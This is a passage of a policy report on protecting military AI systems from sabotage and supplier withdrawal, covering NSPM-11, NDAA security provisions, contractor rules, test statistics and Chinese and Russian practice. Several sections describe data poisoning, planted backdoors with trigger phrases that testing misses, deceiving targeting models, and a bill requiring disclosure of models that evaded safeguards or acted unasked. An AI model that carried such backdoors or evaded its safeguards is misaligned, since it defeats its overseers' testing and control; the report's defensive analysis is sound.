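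Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

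The Pentagon has meanwhile moved away from Claude. In a 20 November interview quoted by Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said the Pentagon was not using the model for "war activities". If that is accurate, the Pentagon took less than nine months to replace a model it had relied on in a war. Michael also complained that Anthropic banned weapons development and battlefield management. That is hard to reconcile with the undisputed record in California, which shows that Anthropic had reduced its demands to two.

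### Allied dependence on American suppliers

America's allies have the same problem but less power to solve it. The Pentagon can threaten an American company with the Defense Production Act, while the Danish defence ministry can complain to that company but can't compel it to act.

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. *The Guardian* had reported that Israeli military intelligence was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, and Microsoft found evidence that supported parts of the report. The company was enforcing its own terms of service, which ban mass surveillance of civilians, and no government had ordered it to act. The unit had reportedly begun moving its data elsewhere before it lost access. Whatever its reasons, an American company had ended part of its service to an allied military during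 a war.

Washington can also cut off access itself. In March 2025 it paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week, and the satellite company Maxar confirmed that the US government had suspended Ukrainian accounts on an American image service. Some Europeans then asked whether the United States could disable their F-35 fighters. Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee, said he regretted his part in choosing the aircraft. The Pentagon's F-35 office replied that the aircraft has no kill switch. That is probably true, but an air force's F-35s will still become less useful within months if it stops receiving parts, software and data on enemy radars.

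An AI system that an ally runs on its own computers could lose its value in the same gradual way. It would still work on the day an American supplier left, but the ally would stop receiving new versions while its enemies kept changing their vehicles and jamming. A system that runs on the supplier's cloud would stop at once.

### What each remedy costs

A second supplier reduces the damage from withdrawal if the force has already connected and tested its model. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a supplier withdraws, and that finding a replacement takes six months. The average loss is

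0.05 × 6 = 0.3 months, or about nine days a year.

If a tested alternative can take over in two weeks, the average falls to less than one day. However, the force pays to maintain two systems every year and may need the second only once. Staff also have to use the second model regularly, because models respond differently to the same instructions.

The calculation depends on the second supplier still being available when the first one leaves. That is a reasonable assumption for the Pentagon, which has cleared eight companies for its classified networks. For an ally worried that Washington might cut it off, eight American companies are more like one supplier, because a single export order could stop them all.

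A military that holds a local copy of the weights can keep its system running after a supplier leaves, but it has to buy the chips, employ people who can run them and protect the weights from theft. Some developers will refuse to hand over the weights, their most valuable asset, or will charge heavily for them. The Pentagon already had static copies of Claude that Anthropic could not shut down, but it also wanted certainty about future versions and permitted uses. NSPM-11 has since turned that demand into a general rule on vendor control.

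Escrow is a compromise in which the developer deposits the weights, software and instructions with a third party, which releases them to the customer if the developer goes bankrupt or breaks the contract. The customer avoids holding the file in peacetime, and the developer keeps control unless one of those conditions is met. But the deposit is another copy that a spy could steal, and lawyers could spend weeks arguing about whether the conditions for release had been met. Escrow also works only if the customer has practised running the model and has suitable computers ready. An ally would want the deposit on its own territory, where an American order could not easily stop the release.

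A domestic model gives a country the most control and usually costs the most. In January 2026 France announced an agreement that gives its armed forces access to models from Mistral, a French company, on computers under French control. Few other countries have a developer as good as Mistral, and a country that trains its own model may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on something weaker than the American product its soldiers use at home. Even Mistral trains its models on Nvidia's chips. A country can save most of the training cost by adapting a foreign open-weight model, but it inherits whatever the original developer trained into that model.

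## American law, contracts and testing rules

American rules now address both sabotage by a rival and withdrawal by a supplier, but nearly all the new rules apply to government officials. Companies still work mainly under older contract clauses, which protect documents and computer networks. Congress and the president have both ordered the Pentagon to extend that protection to models, weights and training data. There is little public information about whether the Pentagon has met its deadlines.

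### What NSPM-11 requires

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. Its policy has four headings: adoption, adaptation of commercial models to military needs, assurance and accountability. Under assurance, the White House tells agencies to make sure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also test each system's security and performance.

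The rule concerns what a company could do, so a supplier that runs a model on its own servers would seem to break it, even if it never intended to switch the model off. A copy on the Pentagon's own computers comes much closer to compliance, provided that the maker has no remote access and the Pentagon decides when to install a new version.

The wording leaves unclear whether government consent applies only to modifications. In the White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum, "prior approval" also covers disabling and degrading a system. On that reading, but not the narrower one, an agency could agree in advance that a supplier may suspend service if, for example, someone steals its login keys.

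No agency can follow the rule to the letter against an adversary. An enemy can degrade a detector by hanging netting over the launcher it is meant to find, and no contract binds him. A supplier can still interfere after a contract clause forbids it, so the "other means" have to include technical ones, such as computers that reject any update a government tester has not signed. Neither contracts nor technical measures of this kind remove a backdoor that the supplier built in before delivery.

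Government agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly shown a pattern of conduct that conflicts with the policy, even if those companies work only as subcontractors. If an agency terminates a contract "for default", it holds the company at fault, and the company may have to pay the extra cost of a replacement. Termination "for convenience" requires no fault, and the government usually pays for the work already done. An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year but must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days.

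Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI* predicts that officials will turn all four headings into contract requirements. It interprets the termination order as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The White House does not define a "pattern of conduct", so suppliers have to guess how many disagreements would count as one.

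### The tasks due in September and October

The memorandum gave agencies 90 or 120 days for a series of tasks, which made them due on 3 September and 3 October 2026. These are the ones that matter most for protection:

| Due | Task | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Update the directive on autonomous weapons | Secretary of defense |
| 3 September | Policy for governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems, White House budget office |
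| 3 September | Plan for secure computing centres and an AI test range | White House science adviser and budget office |
| 3 September | Classified annex | Not named |
| 3 October | Faster purchasing of the newest models from several vendors | Pentagon, intelligence agencies |
| 3 October | Partnerships with willing companies against theft and distillation | Pentagon, Department of Energy, intelligence agencies |
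| 3 October | Shared exchanges of data and models | Pentagon, Department of Energy, intelligence agencies |
| 3 October | Strategy with baseline security practices for AI | Pentagon, intelligence agencies |
| 3 October | Standard methods for testing AI | National Security Agency (NSA), director of national intelligence |

Outsiders can't easily tell which of these tasks the agencies have finished. White House officials review the security baseline and the test methods before publication, so an agency could meet its deadline months before the public sees anything. As of late November 2026, it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued even the new weapons directive, although earlier versions were public.

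That directive, number 3000.09, dates from 2012. Its 2023 version already calls for protection against tampering and for tests showing that a weapon works against an enemy who adapts. An update could leave that wording in place but weaken its effect by shortening the reviews that enforce it. A Mondaq article written before the update was due said it could radically change the American approach to AI in war.

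Through the voluntary partnerships, the government can help companies vet their staff, which they struggle to do alone, and offer them threat intelligence and joint red-team exercises.

The shared exchanges are supposed to make models available across several separate networks. That means more copies, and RAND's researchers had warned about extra copies in less secure places. Sharing may still be worthwhile if one well-tested model replaces several poorly tested ones.

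The memorandum's definition of AI incident response covers accidental as well as deliberate failures, so a unit can start repairing a system before anyone has established whether a foreign state was responsible.

### What Congress ordered in the 2026 defence act

A president can replace a memorandum at will, as Trump did with Biden's, but a statute lasts until Congress changes it. Congress put several orders on AI security into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets defence policy.

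The first, section 1512, requires the secretary of defense to write a security policy for all the department's AI. The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) lists threats that the policy must cover, including altered models, prompt injection, data leaks, copying a model through its answers, and model files that run hostile code when loaded. The policy must also set standards for testing and monitoring and specify the training that staff need. It was due on 16 June 2026, 180 days after the president signed the act.

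The secretary also had to review how well the department's existing practices work and report to the two armed services committees by 31 August. The report had to cover AI that employees use without permission, including models from foreign countries of concern. That requirement was reasonable, since Pentagon employees had connected their work computers to DeepSeek in 2025. Congress did not require the secretary to publish either document, and it is unclear whether he met the two deadlines.

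The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for any AI system it acquires, together with the system's weights, source code, training data, development methods and evaluation software. The rules should eventually reach companies, since they would apply to anyone who develops, deploys, stores or hosts this technology for the department, including cloud companies. The framework has to cover disloyal insiders, poisoned data, counterfeit parts, tampering and theft, with stricter security where theft or tampering would do more harm.

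Contractors would have to give the most capable systems protection similar to that of national security systems, the government networks that handle classified information or command military forces. That is a high standard for the leading AI companies, which outside estimates put at only about SL3 on RAND's five-level security scale.

To enforce the framework, the secretary must amend the Pentagon's procurement rules "or take other similar action". The statute calls for requirements narrowly tailored to what each company does, and it directs the secretary to weigh the benefit of better security against the harm of slowing AI development. This gives the secretary more discretion than an article in Lawfare implies when it says that the standards will become requirements for all relevant procurement contracts.

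Procurement rules may also miss some of the most important suppliers. The Pentagon made its 2025 award to OpenAI through an "other transaction", a type of agreement that exists partly to let technology companies avoid the ordinary procurement rules. Section 1513 covers "a contract or other agreement", so Congress evidently wanted to include such deals. But the Pentagon would have to write the requirements into each agreement or impose them some other way.

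The only date in section 1513 is 16 June 2026, when the secretary owed Congress a progress update. Neither the framework nor the procurement rule has a deadline. Both could take years, since the Pentagon announced its existing certification scheme for contractors' computers in 2019 and began putting it into contracts in November 2025.

Section 1533 of the FY2026 NDAA creates a team to assess AI models. The team must develop a department-wide framework of performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives deadlines of June 2026 for setting up the team and June 2027 for the framework. According to the summary attached to the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), the team must also assess major AI systems by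 2028 and will close by 2030. Maven helped choose targets in a war in early 2026, so its assessment under this section could come almost two years later. It is unclear whether the Pentagon set up the team on time.

The last of the four, the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), applies to the NSA, which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own. It requires the agency's director to write guidance for defending AI against theft or sabotage by other states, publish it at a suitable classification level and keep it up to date. Lawfare notes that the NSA's AI Security Center is responsible for this work. The centre had already published advice on deploying AI securely and protecting training data. The new guidance should deal with much stronger attackers, but companies can ignore it unless a contract requires them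 to follow it.

### One contractor, from bid to incident report

Suppose a firm with 80 employees wants to sell the Pentagon the vehicle detector described earlier. It must first satisfy the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which section 1513 is meant to extend. Because the firm will handle sensitive but unclassified drone footage, it needs level 2 of three, which has 110 requirements, such as a second factor at login and encryption of stored files. Depending on the contract, the firm assesses itself or pays an accredited assessor. A senior manager then confirms each year that the firm still complies, and a knowingly false statement can make the firm liable for three times the government's loss.

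The certificate mostly covers the security of the firm's computers, not its model. An assessor checks who can open the folder of training images but not whether the launchers in them are labeled correctly, so the firm could pass with a poisoned dataset. The firm also has to show that its detector doesn't contain a banned Chinese model, which may be difficult if it built the detector from one that somebody had renamed.

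After winning the contract, the firm starts writing the detector's software, and its programmers want to use an AI assistant. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, signed an instruction on AI-assisted programming, "Accelerated Mission Software", on 31 August 2026. It took effect on 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). The instruction governs the department's own offices and would normally apply to contractors through their contracts.

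MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that developers must treat code from an AI as unverified and remain fully responsible for it. They must review and test it much as they would code written by hand. If the AI changes anything critical to security or safety, a person must approve the change. Nobody may give non-public Pentagon information to an AI assistant unless the assistant is approved and runs on the department's systems.

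The assistant has to meet the Pentagon's AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide, which adapts the department's ordinary security procedure to AI. Under that procedure, a programme estimates how much damage a failure would do, chooses protections to match, tests them, and asks a senior official to accept the remaining risk in writing. The supplier must also promise in its contract not to train outside models on the government's data or prompts, and must let the department audit how people use the assistant.

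The firm then has to record which models, versions and "significant" datasets it used to generate or test the software. The record goes into a package of evidence alongside the list of software components. If someone later discovers a backdoor in the coding assistant, investigators can look up which programs it helped to write. But the word "significant" could leave a poisoned dataset unrecorded. A few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant a crude backdoor, and firms would not consider a collection that small significant until the backdoor caused problems.

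The instruction also encourages teams to reuse existing software, including open-source software, and to share their code across the department. This saves money and lets many people inspect the same code, but one malicious package, like the fake PyTorch component of 2022, could spread to many programmes. Teams have to remove sensitive information before they share anything, and some classified and national security work has exemptions or extra rules.

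The finished detector also needs an official's approval before it can connect to a military network. If the Pentagon follows NSPM-11 closely, each material change afterwards will need the government's consent. For a detector that the firm retrains every month on new footage, someone in the government has to decide each time whether the change is material.

Suppose a contractor finds that an intruder has copied an AI model's weights. A standard clause in most defence contracts gives it 72 hours to report a cyber incident that affects sensitive defence information or the computers that hold it. It must also preserve copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days in case the Pentagon wants to examine them. These rules are fairly mature because foreign hackers have been stealing contractors' files for many years.

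The same clause fits other attacks badly because it defines a cyber incident as something done through computer networks. If an enemy paints its trucks and the detector misses them, no network is involved, and the firm may never hear about the failure because the drone crew saw it, not the firm. A bribed labeller who marks launchers as vans is a borderline case. Someone has to collect reports from units in the field as well as from suppliers, and whoever writes the incident rules under section 1513 would be a natural choice.

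### How much a passed test can prove

NSPM-11 asks for standard test methods, and a contract might well require a maximum failure rate. Suppose testers want to show that the detector misses fewer than 1 truck in 1,000. They run n independent trials and see no misses. If the true miss rate were p, they would see none with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below p, this has to be no more than 0.05, which gives roughly

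n = 3 / p.

If p is 0.001, the testers need about 3,000 trials without a miss. Running that many is easy with stored photographs but expensive with real trucks. If the supplier delivers six new versions a year and the testers start over with each one, they need about 18,000 trials a year.

Even then, the result holds only for conditions like those in the trials. If none of the trucks carries a backdoor's trigger, 3 million trials will reveal no more about the backdoor than 3,000 would. Testers also need a red team with time to study the model and search for its weak points. The red team's results are harder to write into a contract, because whether a team can break the model in three weeks depends heavily on the team.

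A sensible contract would therefore ask for both, and repeat the cheaper trials after every update. It would also give the red team access to the weights, since a rival may have stolen them. Suppliers of large commercial models have good reasons to resist giving that access. The Pentagon has more power to insist on it before signing the contract than after its staff depend on the product.

### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

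Banks and Gillibrand introduced their bill, S. 5601, on 29 September 2026, and it went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). It would cover companies that hold or seek Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total, if they have also spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that has. The bill could therefore cover a software firm that builds on another company's large model.

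When it bids, each company would have to describe how it vets staff, controls access to its weights and protects its supply chain. At least every 90 days, it would have to certify that the information was still correct. It would also have to report suspected espionage, theft or sabotage, within 72 hours if the incident posed an acute risk to national security. The secretary would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees, so Congress should hear of a serious theft within ten days of its discovery.

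The limit for other problems is seven days after the company realises they are material. Vincent reports that these include vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour, and that companies would also have to disclose past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without being asked. Misbehaviour and sabotage can look alike at first, so it makes sense to collect reports of both in one place.

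A contract clause already requires defence contractors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. The bill's main addition is to cover the model wherever the company keeps it. At present, if a thief copied a commercial model's weights from a research network that holds no Pentagon information, the company could argue that the existing clause doesn't apply, even though the same model runs on the Pentagon's classified networks.

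The bill's reporting deadline runs from discovery, which may come too late if a thief copies the weights overnight. If the company limits outgoing data so that the theft takes weeks, and notices on the third day, its report is due by the sixth and the government may still be able to help. The reporting rule is therefore much more useful at a company that already limits outgoing data in this way.

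The threshold also leaves out our detector firm and the company that labels its photographs. Extending the whole bill to every supplier would create more paperwork than the Pentagon could handle. A threshold based on what a system does would probably work better. A $5 million model that picks out targets may deserve closer attention than a $150 million contract for help with memos.

Companies will also worry that an honest account of a break-in could give the Pentagon a reason to end the contract, which gives them an incentive to interpret "material" narrowly. Another worry is that the reports would put the weaknesses of the largest AI suppliers in one government archive, which foreign intelligence services would want to read. Neither problem justifies leaving the Pentagon uninformed about thefts, but the regulations would have to deal with both.

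### The fiscal 2027 act

Few bills of this kind pass on their own. Those that become law usually do so as part of the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year since 1961. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *S. 4784* (2026), the Senate's version of the act for fiscal 2027, came out of committee on 15 June.

Members of Congress have proposed both voluntary and compulsory approaches. Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican, proposed a voluntary one for the House version. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Jackson, 2026) would require the secretary to write guidance on insiders and espionage within 180 days, assess the risks within a year and report to Congress by July 2028. It covers any contractor that develops, maintains or operates AI for the Pentagon and has access to the systems or related technical information, with no minimum contract value. Contractors would not have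 to adopt any of the measures. It is unclear whether the House accepted the amendment.

The compulsory notice system in S. 5601 grew out of Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, introduced in June, The Vanguard USA reports. The text Congress published for S. 4656, which she introduced on 2 June, covers theft of information about a model through insiders or people with hidden affiliations. It also covers compromises of the software, hardware, cloud services or data used to build a model, if they could reasonably affect what the Pentagon receives. This is broad enough to include a poisoned dataset, which the existing contract clause may not cover.

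Neither approach had become law by late November. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November and will take over the committees when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The outgoing Congress still has to reconcile the House and Senate versions of the defence act. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the outcome as uncertain, mainly because of disputes over total spending and a possible return to war with Iran. AI security is a minor issue by comparison, and negotiators could easily keep or drop it in a deal about something else.

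Tim Kaine, a Democrat on the Senate committee, told reporters he expects Congress to settle the act together with defence spending (Defense Daily, *Kaine*). The government runs out of money on 11 December if Congress doesn't act. Bills expire if they haven't passed when the current Congress ends, so Banks and Gillibrand might have to start again in January. Their chances could be better then, because Gillibrand's party will have the majority and Democrats have promised close scrutiny of the Pentagon's contracts. Jackson is seeking the top Republican post on the House committee, where he could press to keep guidance voluntary.

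### What is binding and who checks

| Rule | Does it bind companies? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| NSPM-11 | Only through their contracts | Agencies, which report to White House advisers |
| Section 1512 | No, it binds the Pentagon | Armed services committees |
| Section 1513 | Once the Pentagon writes the requirements | Not yet specified |
| Section 1533 | No, it binds the Pentagon | A team under the Pentagon's AI chief |
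| Section 6601 | No, companies may ignore the guidance | Nobody |
| Existing certification and incident clauses | Yes | The company, outside assessors or the Pentagon |
| Software instruction | Through contracts and approvals | Pentagon reviewers |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Not yet law | Pentagon, then Congress |

Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, companies can also voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release. The order rules out any compulsory licence, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). The Pentagon could still make such a review a condition of its own contracts, because as a customer it can set terms that a regulator can't impose.

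The White House states that the NSPM-11 memorandum creates no enforceable rights, so private citizens can't use it to go to court. If an agency ignores a deadline, only the president and his staff can do much about it. Congress can ask questions about the defence act's deadlines and withhold money, but only if it notices that a report is missing.

The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer leads the assessment team under section 1533. This is a weakness because his office also promotes Maven and is judged partly on how many people use AI. Even if he is honest, he may find it awkward to report that a system he has praised in public is easy to sabotage. Someone who doesn't answer for adoption figures would be a better choice to lead the assessments.

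The department has such a person, its director of operational testing, who reports to Congress as well as to the secretary. In May 2025, however, Hegseth ordered the director's office cut from 94 people to 46. According to the Congressional Research Service, section 1507 of the 2026 act now bars the secretary from eliminating certain cyber red teams that support operational tests without first giving Congress a certification.

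A proposed new command for robotic weapons raises a similar problem. The Senate's fiscal 2027 act would give the command authority over operational testing and its own budget, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A command that needs a weapon quickly shouldn't be the only one to decide whether it passed, though operators should take part in tests because they know best what the weapon will face.

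### Orders to hurry and orders to be careful

Commentators disagree about whether NSPM-11 sacrifices security for speed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. OODA Loop's *The AI National Security Memorandum Strengthens U.S. Competitive Edge* argues that critics overlook how much of the memorandum concerns security, resilience and accountability. Both descriptions fit the text. The White House wants the most advanced models available "without delay" and rigorous testing, but does not say which officials should choose when they can't have both.

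The timetable favours speed over security. The Pentagon announced its agreements with eight companies in May, five months before the security baseline and test methods were due. The order to buy models faster had the same deadline as those two tasks, so officials had to redesign purchasing before they knew what security to require. The planned AI test range depends on money that Congress may not provide.

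Weapons programmes are under similar pressure. On 30 September Hegseth ordered a new office to develop a purchasing process for autonomous systems that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. National Law Review reports that the Army plans to field autonomous combat vehicles and weapons faster by fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027. The assessment framework under section 1533 is due about four months before that. If it slips by half a year, as such documents often do, the Army could field some of the weapons before the framework is ready.

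Congress also favored speed when it told the secretary to weigh the harm of slowing AI down. That instruction is reasonable, because useless security rules do damage. But section 1513 does not require officials who rush a system into service to weigh the harm an attack could do.

Adopting AI quickly and keeping it secure don't always conflict. A department that can install a new model quickly can also replace a compromised one quickly. Section 1534 of the defence act requires the Pentagon to set up isolated computing environments where staff can experiment with AI. A unit could start learning a new tool there while testers are still examining it, and a hidden flaw would do little damage.

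Section 1521 tries to shorten the approval process by setting mandatory timelines for the officials who approve cloud-based systems. Its effect on security will depend on what happens when an official misses a deadline. If the decision then goes to a superior, the rule mostly removes idle waiting. But if people come to treat a missed deadline as approval, a foreign intelligence service only has to keep a flaw hidden until the deadline passes.

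## How China, Russia, Britain and NATO protect their systems

American policy relies mainly on contracts and tests, because private companies supply most of the AI. China and Russia put more effort into excluding foreign technology, although neither can yet do without it. Britain makes each project collect evidence that its system is trustworthy. NATO has little power over its members' weapons and works mostly through common principles.

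### What Chinese officers write about deception

In May 2025 *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the commission that runs China's armed forces, described how to attack an enemy's AI through its data, algorithms and computing power, according to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025). An army can corrupt the data with coatings and emitters that make one vehicle look like another to radar and thermal cameras. It can confuse the algorithms with inputs that send them on fruitless searches. To strain computing power, it can bomb a data centre or fill the area with so much electronic noise that the enemy's computers can't keep up. The newspaper recommended attacking all three at once.

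The People's Liberation Army (PLA) has practised deceiving AI-assisted targeting in an exercise at Zhurihe, a desert training ground. The Red side set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. This fooled the Blue side's sensors and AI-assisted targeting, and Blue's guns revealed their positions by firing. The umpires ruled that Blue had lost more than half its firing units before it began to move. The PLA chooses which exercises to publicise, and the published account doesn't separate the software's mistakes from the officers'.

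Chinese officers also prepare for their own AI to be wrong. *PLA Daily* warned in April 2025 that commanders could become too dependent on technology. It proposed adding deception to simulations so that operators practise spotting and overruling bad AI advice. Defense One also mentions recent guidance on how units collect, label and track data.

These articles are not orders, and the three-part scheme is better read as authorised thinking than as doctrine. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, points out that nothing appears in *PLA Daily* without authorisation. If the newspaper repeats a view for years, the institution is therefore willing to endorse it, whatever officers privately think. Articles in military journals carry less weight because they give the views of individuals. When Bresnick (2024) reviewed the field in *China's Military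 AI Roadblocks*, the PLA had published no official guidance on "intelligentized" warfare, its term for war with AI.

Bresnick studied 59 Chinese journal papers from 2020 to 2022 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of them and defence industry staff wrote 16. The writers raised much the same worries as those in the American studies: poisoned training data, inputs that fool image recognition, tampering with algorithms and weak testing. Some feared that a commander could never know whether an enemy was already inside his network. Proposed remedies included networks that keep working after damage, and blockchains, which are shared records that are hard to alter secretly. Like a digital signature, a blockchain can't show that the data was correct when it was recorded.

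The PLA also lacks combat data, since China has not fought a war in over four decades. Its exercises are smaller and less intense than real fighting, and experts from the Dalian Naval Academy complained that some records existed only on paper. A force with little data of its own is tempted to use outside data, which an enemy may have tampered with. These complaints are several years old, and the experts may not have known about secret work. The PLA has since gained more to protect. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined thousands of PLA tenders from 2023 and 2024 and found requests for AI in every domain, including decision-support systems.

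There is little public evidence of what the PLA spends on protecting its AI systems. Breaking Defense (2021) published a study of 350 unclassified Chinese military contracts, none of which focused on resilient networks or secure datasets. The PLA may well classify such contracts, so their absence from the study doesn't show that none exist.

Attention to data has grown. Lim searched *PLA Daily* by keyword and counted nine articles in 2018 that linked AI to data quality or related topics, 77 in 2025 and 71 in the first half of 2026. But he found none that connected Xi Jinping's purges of senior officers with the quality of the data. Officers who have seen their superiors purged have reason to exaggerate their units' readiness, and decision-support systems may then learn from their reports. However, new disciplinary rules at the end of 2025 warned against "fabricated training results".

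False reports by frightened officers could help a foreign service, though they are not themselves foreign interference. If many genuine reports are inflated, a planted one is harder to notice. Systems that learn mostly from sensor data, such as vehicle detectors, are much less exposed to this problem.

### The Ministry of State Security's warnings

China's civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, publishes its warnings on the messaging service WeChat. These are official statements but not binding rules. Cai reported in *China's spy agency warns of national security threats from AI technology* that an early list of risks, from November 2023, included data manipulation and effects on the military. In April 2026 the minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in the Communist Party's main theory journal that military AI was becoming a key front in the rivalry between great powers, according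 to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026).

The ministry's fullest statement on training data came in August 2025. As Zou (2025) reported in *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*, it cited research in which 0.01 per cent of false text increased a model's harmful outputs by 11.2 per cent. That share sounds tiny, but it is a lot of text. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, and 0.01 per cent of that is

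0.0001 × 14,800,000,000,000 = 1.48 billion tokens,

or about 880,000 documents of the length used in the British and American poisoning experiments. In those experiments 250 documents were enough to plant a crude backdoor. The two results measure different kinds of harm, but a saboteur may need far less text than the ministry's figure implies.

The ministry proposed stricter supervision of data sources, risk assessments and systematic cleaning. Zhang Xi, a professor of cyber security in Beijing, told Zou that China is especially vulnerable because Chinese text makes up only 1.3 per cent of the world's large-model datasets. Developers fill the gap with machine translations and synthetic text. Zhang wants national data platforms and criminal penalties for deliberate poisoning. Shen Yang of Tsinghua University was less worried and thought that attempts to manipulate AI were usually isolated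 acts.

Chinese officials use the word "poisoning" for unwelcome political content as well as for sabotage. One of Zhang's examples was foreign models that produced separatist content about Tibet. In December 2025 a ministry post warned about models "systematically biased toward Western perspectives". China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026), which reports the post, traces the "poisoning" wording to a long habit of describing unwanted information as contamination. In July 2025 the ministry warned that hostile forces abroad could use manipulated algorithms to incite unrest, the party newspaper Global Times (2025) reported.

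The party's control of algorithms follows from this concern. Since 2022 companies have had to register recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion. Under a technical standard from 2024, developers of public chatbots should not collect text from a source if more than 5 per cent of it is illegal or harmful. That limit may keep out a dissident website, but it is a poor defence against sabotage. A site with 10,000 pages could contain 500 poisoned ones and still meet the limit, and a page with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish might not count as harmful.

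These controls apply to services for the public, so they protect the PLA's own models only indirectly, if at all. They may also do some damage if CrowdStrike was right that political training made DeepSeek's code less secure.

Fear of deliberate poisoning has some basis. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), a post on the website of West Point's Lieber Institute, argues that the United States should secretly poison its adversaries' military AI. *淺談中共兵棋推演變革*, a paper on the Taiwanese navy's website, recommends poisoning the data behind the PLA's wargaming software. Both are proposals, not government policy, but they are publicly available, including to Chinese intelligence officers.

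### China's replacement of foreign chips and software

On 21 July 2025 China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips, devices and software could contain backdoors, according to Trivium China's *State security warns of "backdoors" in foreign tech products* (2025). Ten days later the internet regulator questioned Nvidia. Chinese officials had already begun to replace foreign products. In December 2023 a state testing centre published a list of 18 "safe and reliable" processors for government computers, all from Chinese companies.

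Chinese officials then told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, according to Reuters' *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025). Centres less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them. The Reuters report relies on two unnamed sources. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025) lists the ban as in force but says the order was "reportedly" given, so it adds little independent confirmation.

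Chinese chips protect a military data centre from an American order to stop supplies or updates, but not from a bribed engineer at the Chinese factory. Switching to them is also expensive for a force that planned around foreign hardware. In 2021 Breaking Defense described China's military AI strategy as entirely dependent on chips designed by American companies.

Chinese programmers have been slower to give up foreign models. A ban on foreign technology works only if people have a domestic product they are willing to use, and many programmers want Claude or GPT for writing code. Neither officially supports users in mainland China, so programmers reach them through relay services, which pass requests to the foreign developer. In June 2026 the ministry warned that some relays store users' data without adequate encryption or secretly substitute a cheaper model, as The Star's *Leaks and backdoors*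 (2026) reported. Some also contain backdoors that could be used to steal accounts and watch developers' machines. If an engineer at a defence firm uses a relay, his code passes through an unknown middleman and then to an American company.

### Russia's imported parts

Russia is trying to replace foreign technology in much worse conditions. TSMC made Russia's best-known home-designed processors, Elbrus and Baikal, in Taiwan, but stopped after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. That year the Royal United Services Institute, a London research centre, examined 27 Russian military systems and found at least 450 kinds of foreign-made component, most of them from American companies.

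Russia also depends on foreign hardware for military AI. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence published details of the parts in a captured Russian attack drone, the V2U, which can search for targets by itself. It said the drone's computer was a Chinese board built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin module. Ukraine has a reason to stress such finds because it wants its allies to tighten sanctions, but it also published photographs that others can check. The hardware doesn't show who checked the training images or how well Russia tested the model against deception.

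In March 2022 President Putin ordered state bodies to stop using foreign software on important critical infrastructure by January 2025. The armed forces had already begun moving to Astra Linux, a Russian operating system. Astra is based on Debian, a free system maintained by volunteers around the world, so Russian engineers still have to check a lot of foreign code. Checking a foreign AI model would be harder, because no one can read its weights the way engineers read code.

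Russia's Federal Service for Technical and Export Control, part of the defence ministry, sets security rules for government systems. Its public catalogue of threats includes the theft of training data, data poisoning, evasion and the replacement of one model with another. Its newer requirements for state information systems, which took effect in March 2026, cover AI and forbid agencies to pass restricted information to a model's developer, even to improve the model. The Pentagon has a similar requirement for suppliers of coding assistants. The Russian requirements don't show what the army requires of its drones.

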